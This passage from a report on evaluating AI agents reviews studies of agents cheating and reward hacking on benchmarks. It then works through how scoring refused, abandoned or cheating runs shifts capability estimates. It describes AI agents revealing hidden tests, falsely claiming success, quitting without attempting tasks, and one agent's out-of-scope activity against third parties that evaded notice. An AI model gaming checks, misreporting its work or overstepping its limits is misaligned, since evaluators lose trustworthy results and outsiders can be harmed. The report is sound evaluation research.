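*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* also describes a study by Gomez that measured both cheating and success in eight models. Cheating fell from 23.6% to 15.0% when agents had a structured channel for reporting problems, with no statistically detectable loss in completed tasks or increase in cost. A simple instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 16.9% but raised costs by 16.6%. Combining a policy against cheating with the reporting channel eliminated cheating in six of the eight models.

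Warnings alone can be weak. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as cheating. A prompt that drew attention to valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 points. These tasks didn't generally force agents to choose between cheating and failing, and cheating was actually least common, at 16.3%, on a task where the data contained nothing to learn. So agents don't cheat only when they are stuck. (The judges were lenient on that task. Agents often read the hidden answers, but this counted as cheating only if the final solution used them.)

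*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism for cases where agents are stuck. It identifies a pattern of internal activity in three open models that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern rose over the turns before an agent cheated. Weakening it moderately made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but weakening it too much made the model read failing tests as passing and so falsely claim success. If the pattern works similarly in other agents, telling an agent to continue after many failures would be riskier than after one early stop. But in GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern didn't distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that failed honestly.

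Giving agents a way to quit also doesn't rule out cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 20,111 agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* problems, and all were told to write ABORT and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Cheating still emerged and spread. Since every agent had this option, the experiments can't show how much more they would have cheated without it.

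Even a one-sentence change can be hard to interpret. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) adds a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that the agent should leave the test failing and explain the conflict. This allows an honest failure, but it also settles which instruction the agent should follow. The study records cheating, reports of the conflict and false claims that all tests passed. An evaluator would need the same information about the effects of a continuation message. *The Troy Moment* (2026) also keeps an impossible task fixed while varying the wording of the instructions, claims of authority and what agents learn about their peers. Neither study uses a hacking task that the agent could solve with more effort, where the case for persistence is strongest.

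### Keeping the pressure and adding the exit

An evaluator can encourage an agent to persist and still give it a way to stop. The scaffold could include a tool for reporting that a task seems impossible or would require going out of scope. After the first report, the scaffold would log it and send a continuation message repeating the limits and making clear that the agent has no new permission and that leaving the task unsolved is acceptable. If the agent reported the same problem again after more work, the run would end.

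On Scrambled Note, this would give the first agent a chance to notice that the script is reversible. If the garbled text had been left out of the folder by mistake, the agent would report that instead, and staff could fix the task. In Gomez's study, 99.4% of agents' diagnoses of defective tasks were accurate. Reports like these might have helped AISI discover its misconfigured tasks sooner, though a hacking agent usually has less evidence to work from than an agent looking at a faulty test.

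Agents might use the exit to avoid work. Permission to quit made some models quit far more often in the selective-quitting study, and Claude models in Souly and colleagues' study called a completion tool without attempting the task. Requiring further work after the first report limits this, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that stopping after several unproductive reminders loses little. Nobody has tested the exit, the message and the limit together on cyber tasks, so the case for combining them relies on separate experiments, most of them about coding.

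Reviewers would still need to read the transcripts. An agent can ignore the exit, and reviewers have to check that a reported failure was honest and that a success came by a permitted route. They shouldn't rely much on the agent's own account. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

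Reviewing a transcript after a run can correct the score, but it can't protect anyone the agent has already attacked. The unsanctioned activity at AISI began on 25 July, and staff noticed it three days later through unusual network traffic. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents. AISI now plans to monitor runs as they happen, restrict internet access and check that tasks have a permitted solution. The Hacker News reports that blocking bad actions in real time is difficult in cyber tests because the permitted actions also look like attacks.

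## How scoring choices change published capability estimates

Even when reviewers have read every transcript and agree on which runs succeeded honestly, which were serious attempts that failed, and which ended because the agent refused or gave up, they still have to decide how to count each kind of run. Different choices can produce very different scores from the same transcripts.

### Three scores from the same runs

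The numbers in this example are invented. An agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds in 35, tries seriously and fails in another 35, and refuses or gives up early in the remaining 30. Those 30 count as unattempted runs, even if the agent read a file or two before it stopped.

| What the evaluator does with the unattempted runs | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts them as failures | 35 / 100 | 35% |
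| Leaves them out | 35 / 70 | 50% |
| Counts them as successes | (35 + 30) / 100 | 65% |

Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have succeeded if the agent had tried. If that share is q, the success rate would have been:

Success rate = 35% + 30% × q

Counting the runs the agent did not attempt as failures amounts to assuming that it would have failed all of them, and counting them as successes amounts to assuming that it would have succeeded in all of them. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that it would have succeeded in 50% of them, the same rate as in the runs it did attempt.

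That assumption is right only if refusing and giving up have nothing to do with how hard the task is. Suppose that half of the 100 runs are on easy tasks, where the agent succeeds two times in three when it tries, and half are on hard tasks, where it succeeds one time in five. It skips 5 of the easy runs and 25 of the hard ones. It then succeeds in 30 of the 45 easy runs it attempts and 5 of the 25 hard ones, which gives the same 35 successes in 70 attempts, or 50%. If it had attempted all 100 runs, it would have succeeded in about 43% of them. For an agent that mostly skipped easy tasks, 50% would be too low.

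Excluding abandoned runs from the score is riskier than excluding runs the agent refused at the outset, because agents often quit when the work is going badly. An agent that succeeded in 35 runs and gave up in the other 65 would score 100% on the runs that remained.

The 65% is an upper bound only if the 35 serious failures remain failures. It counts every unattempted run as a success, but a better scaffold might turn some of the serious failures into successes too.

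The choice can also reverse a ranking. Compare the agent above with a second invented agent that succeeds in 42 of 100 runs and leaves only 5 unattempted:

| | Unattempted runs count as failures | Left out | Count as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that skips 30 runs | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Agent that skips 5 runs | 42% | 44% | 47% |

A company that wants finished work should prefer the agent that skips 5 tasks. An evaluator worried about stolen weights can't tell which model is more capable, because one model's range lies inside the other's.

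Rerunning even a few of the skipped tasks narrows the range. If the evaluator picks 10 of the 30 unattempted runs at random, repeats them with a continuation message or fewer safeguards, and sees 3 succeed, the best estimate of the overall success rate is 44%. The 95% interval for three successes in ten is wide, from about 7% to 65%, but it still narrows the range for the total from 35–65% to about 37–55%. This calculation ignores the chance variation in the original 100 runs. The result describes the agent under the new conditions, so it suits the safety question better than the company's question.

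### Solved at least once in ten attempts

AISI's usual statistic counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the score depends on the pattern of refusals as well as their number. Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 20% chance of success whenever it makes a serious attempt, and it gets ten attempts at each task.

| Refusals | Calculation | Tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
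| None | 1 − 0.80¹⁰ | 89% |
| 30% of attempts, at random | 1 − 0.86¹⁰ | 78% |
| Every attempt at 30% of tasks | 0.7 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰) | 62% |

The average success rate per attempt is 14% in both cases with refusals, so an evaluator who published only that average would hide a 16-point difference between them. AISI's overall refusal figure for B4 has the same limitation.

The effect of refusals on the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in ten attempts depends on how they are distributed and how often the agent otherwise succeeds. Suppose an agent refuses 30% of the time. If each serious attempt has a 5% chance of success, the agent would solve 40% of tasks with no refusals, 30% if it refuses at random, and 28% if it always refuses the same 30% of tasks. With a 50% chance, the figures are 99.9%, 98.7% and 69.9%. A strong agent that refuses at random will usually succeed on another attempt,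 but more attempts don't help with a task it always refuses.

If the agent refuses at random, leaving out the refused attempts doesn't change this statistic, because a task solved in any attempt already counts as solved. The evaluator has to replace the refused attempts to get back to 89%. Counting refusals as successes is worse, because a single refusal would mark the whole task as solved, raising the score to 99.7%. For this statistic, the evaluator should apply the bounds to whole tasks, asking how many unsolved ones the agent might have solved with ten serious attempts.

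### The curve behind the time horizon

The time horizon passes the same uncertainty through a fitted curve, which can enlarge it. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The equation that METR (2026) gives in a post about its modelling assumptions can be written as:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The task length for any other success rate p is:

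Horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The slope is easier to understand as the change in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) each time task length doubles. The example below uses a slope of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling (a β of about 0.87), so each doubling cuts the odds by about 45%, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This slope is realistic, because METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which implies a slope of about 0.57.

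Now suppose that an invented agent has an 8-hour horizon when it tries, but leaves 30% of runs unattempted at every task length. If those runs count as failures, its success rate is 0.7 times what it would otherwise be:

| Task length | Success in attempted runs | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 45% |
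| 8 hours | 50% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 25% |

To succeed in half of all runs, the agent has to succeed in 71% (0.5/0.7) of the runs it attempts. It does that on tasks of about 2 hours 47 minutes, so its horizon has fallen by a factor of about 2.9. It can't reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any length, because it attempts only 70% of runs.

The effect grows quickly with the share of unattempted runs. At this slope, the 50% horizon would shorten by a factor of 1.3 if 10% of runs were unattempted and by a factor of 6.4 if 40% were. If half were, there would be no 50% horizon. The effect is larger for flatter curves. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.4, at which leaving 30% of runs unattempted would shorten the horizon by a factor of nearly 5.

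For comparison, METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates and says it often changes them by a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Leaving a constant 30% of runs unattempted could therefore change the estimates more than either the choice of tasks or the choice of curve.

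### What happens when the curve has no ceiling

The estimate of 2 hours 47 minutes comes from a curve that levels off at a 70% success rate. METR's standard curve always approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an evaluator fits the standard curve to an agent that fails 30% of even the easiest tasks, the curve can only account for those failures with a much flatter slope.

Suppose the evaluator has equal numbers of runs at eleven task lengths, each double the last, from just under a minute to 16 hours. The standard curve fitted to the invented agent's results has a slope of about 0.18 instead of 0.6 and gives a 50% horizon of about 1 hour 34 minutes. It also gives an 80% horizon of about half a minute, although the agent never succeeds in more than 70% of runs at any length. If the evaluator drops the tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon rises to about 2 hours.

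Failures on easy tasks can also raise the 50% horizon. METR found this with Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The better results allowed a steeper curve, and Opus was so close to the limit of METR's task suite that few long tasks constrained the other end of the curve. An agent that refused a few trivial tasks could therefore get a longer published 50% horizon than one that completed them all.

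METR tried several alternatives, including a curve multiplied by 0.995 so that even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. It based that figure loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. An evaluator could replace 0.995 with the share of runs the agent attempted, which would recover the 8-hour horizon in the invented example. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made a similar adjustment at the other end of the curve, adding a parameter for accuracy by chance on multiple-choice tests, where someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right.

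A fixed ceiling works only if the share of unattempted runs is about the same at every task length. In Liu and colleagues' business tasks, very early stops became far more common as the tasks grew. If the same happens on METR's tasks, pass rates alone can't distinguish quitting from difficulty, because both make success fall with length. The evaluator therefore has to count the unattempted runs at each length.

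### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest real case involves cheating. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, for example, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR (2026) then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

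| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

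Leaving out the cheating runs produced an interval with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. Even the full suite has only five tasks out of 228 that take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and none that takes over 30, according to METR's post on modelling assumptions. The two higher estimates are therefore extrapolations well beyond the longest tasks METR tested.

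Rescoring a small number of runs can change a capability estimate substantially. METR used a monitor to check 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers decided that 14 were real cheating. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

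### Why abandoned and refused runs pose the same problem

When an agent cheats, refuses or gives up, the evaluator doesn't learn what an honest, full attempt would have produced. The evaluator can count the run as a failure, discard it, or count it as a success, but each option involves a guess about that missing attempt. Discarding runs distorts the capability estimate most when the behaviour is concentrated in certain tasks. For example, the agent might cheat mainly on the longest tasks, refuse the ones that look most dangerous, or give up on the largest.

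The upper estimates for cheating and refusal rest on different evidence, though. A cheating agent at least got a passing result, and the cheat may have taken skill. A refusal produces no result, so counting it as a success gives only an upper bound on capability, not an estimate of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports raw scores on biology questions alongside upper bounds that count refusals as correct. The tests are question sets rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same. The thresholds are OpenAI's indicative levels for serious concern, based mostly on how well experts do.

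| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In three of the four tests, how refusals are scored doesn't affect whether the model crosses the threshold. The exception is the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. The adjustment raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 54 by changing 16 answers from wrong to right. Astra would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%, and guessing among the four options would have gotten it about 4. Leaving the 16 out gives 38 of 44, or 86%, so the model crosses the threshold if they are left out or counted as correct, but not if they are counted as wrong.

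Counting refusals as correct is a cautious choice for a safety decision, but it makes trends hard to interpret because a model can appear more dangerous when its developer has trained it to refuse more. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in reported scores to its safety training, not to greater capability.

The same system card contains the other approaches. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological knowledge for OpenAI, left out refused questions. For the tests of its most severe biological risk level, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which should refuse far less. If the extra training hasn't changed what the model can do, this is better than any of the bounds because it replaces a guess about the missing answers with actual answers.

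### What evaluators disclose now

METR publishes a good deal about how it treats suspect runs. Besides the re-scored cheating runs, its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report gives the horizon with and without seven flawed tasks, the token budget (32 million per attempt) and a plot of the horizon against tokens used. The notes to that plot explain that some models' scores rise slightly at the very end because the scaffold reminds the agent to submit its work when its tokens are nearly gone. Without that note, a reader might think the agent had been unusually productive with its last few tokens.

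The plot counts every unfinished run as a failure, but the report doesn't give the number of failed runs that the agent itself ended with budget left. METR's 2024 guidelines recommended that evaluators record why each run failed and that a third party be able to check those reasons against the transcripts.

METR also discloses that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve both of these reports before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

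AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It points out that too small a budget makes the estimated horizon too low, and says that disclosure of these limits is "not yet consistent".

OpenAI's card describes several scoring choices for its cyber tests in detail. On a reverse-engineering test, it reports both single attempts and the best of four, counting the tokens from all four attempts for the latter. It also explains a change to ExploitBench scoring that raised the results slightly. But the text doesn't report how many cyber runs ended in a refusal or what the scaffold did when an agent stopped early.

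Tests also differ in whether they give credit for exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. In one ExploitBench task described in the card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published flaw, and completed the attack with that. OpenAI says that this kind of prior exposure may have inflated the results, which reached 100%. This behaviour can earn full marks on ExploitBench, but ExploitGym gives no credit for switching flaws. OpenAI also ran 869 ExploitGym tasks, while Wang and colleagues reported on 898, so even percentages from the same benchmark may have different denominators.

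### A short reporting list

Readers could work out most of these effects themselves from seven pieces of information. The right-hand column shows invented entries for the 100 runs in the first example, treated as ten attempts at each of ten tasks.

| What to report | Why it matters | Example entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping rule | Shows whether the agent or the scaffold ended a failed run | A run ends on a correct submission, a second declaration that the task is impossible, or an exhausted budget |
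| Continuation messages | Shows how much of the persistence came from the evaluator | One fixed message after each stop response; 41 runs received at least one |
| Budget allowed and used | Separates agents that ran out from agents that stopped | 10 million tokens allowed; median use was 9.2 million in serious failures and 0.6 million in abandoned runs |
| Refusal and abandonment rates, by task | Shows whether the agent skipped attempts at random or skipped whole tasks | 18 refusals, 10 of them on one task; 12 abandoned runs |
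| Safeguards | Shows whose access the result describes | Trained refusals on, developer's filters off; prompt states that the test is authorised |
| Exclusions and re-scored runs | Lets readers see who changed the denominator, and why | 4 runs repeated after crashes; no tasks dropped; no cheating found |
| Score under each rule | Shows whether the conclusion depends on the treatment of unattempted runs | 35% as failures, 50% left out, 65% as successes |

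Most of this is already in the evaluator's logs and settings. Sorting the failed runs takes the most work, because someone has to decide whether an agent that wrote three commands and then gave up made a serious attempt. METR's procedure for detecting cheating, in which a monitor flags runs and people review them, could reduce that work. The monitor's mistakes would also affect the bounds. If it misses soft refusals, for instance, they are counted as serious failures, and the upper bound is too low.

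Evaluators may have good reasons to keep some details private. If they publish the exact wording of a continuation message, developers could train models to respond to it. A workable compromise is to publish a summary, as AISI did for its system message. A summary also matters when two scaffolds produce results as different as GPT-5.6 Sol's 18% and 84% on the same finance tasks.

A score on only the tasks that every model attempted at least once would help comparisons between models. Starace did something similar for runs that crashed, keeping only the questions on which every combination of model and scaffold had at least one completed attempt. This scores all the models on the same questions, but it drops every task that any one model always refuses, and safety evaluators may care most about those tasks.

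The evaluator should also choose the headline score before seeing the results. An evaluator who can choose afterwards between 35%, 50% and 65% can make the same agent look safe, average or alarming. METR's rule against exclusions that lower a score doesn't cover exclusions that raise it, and a developer selling a coding agent would gain from leaving out the runs in which its product gave up.
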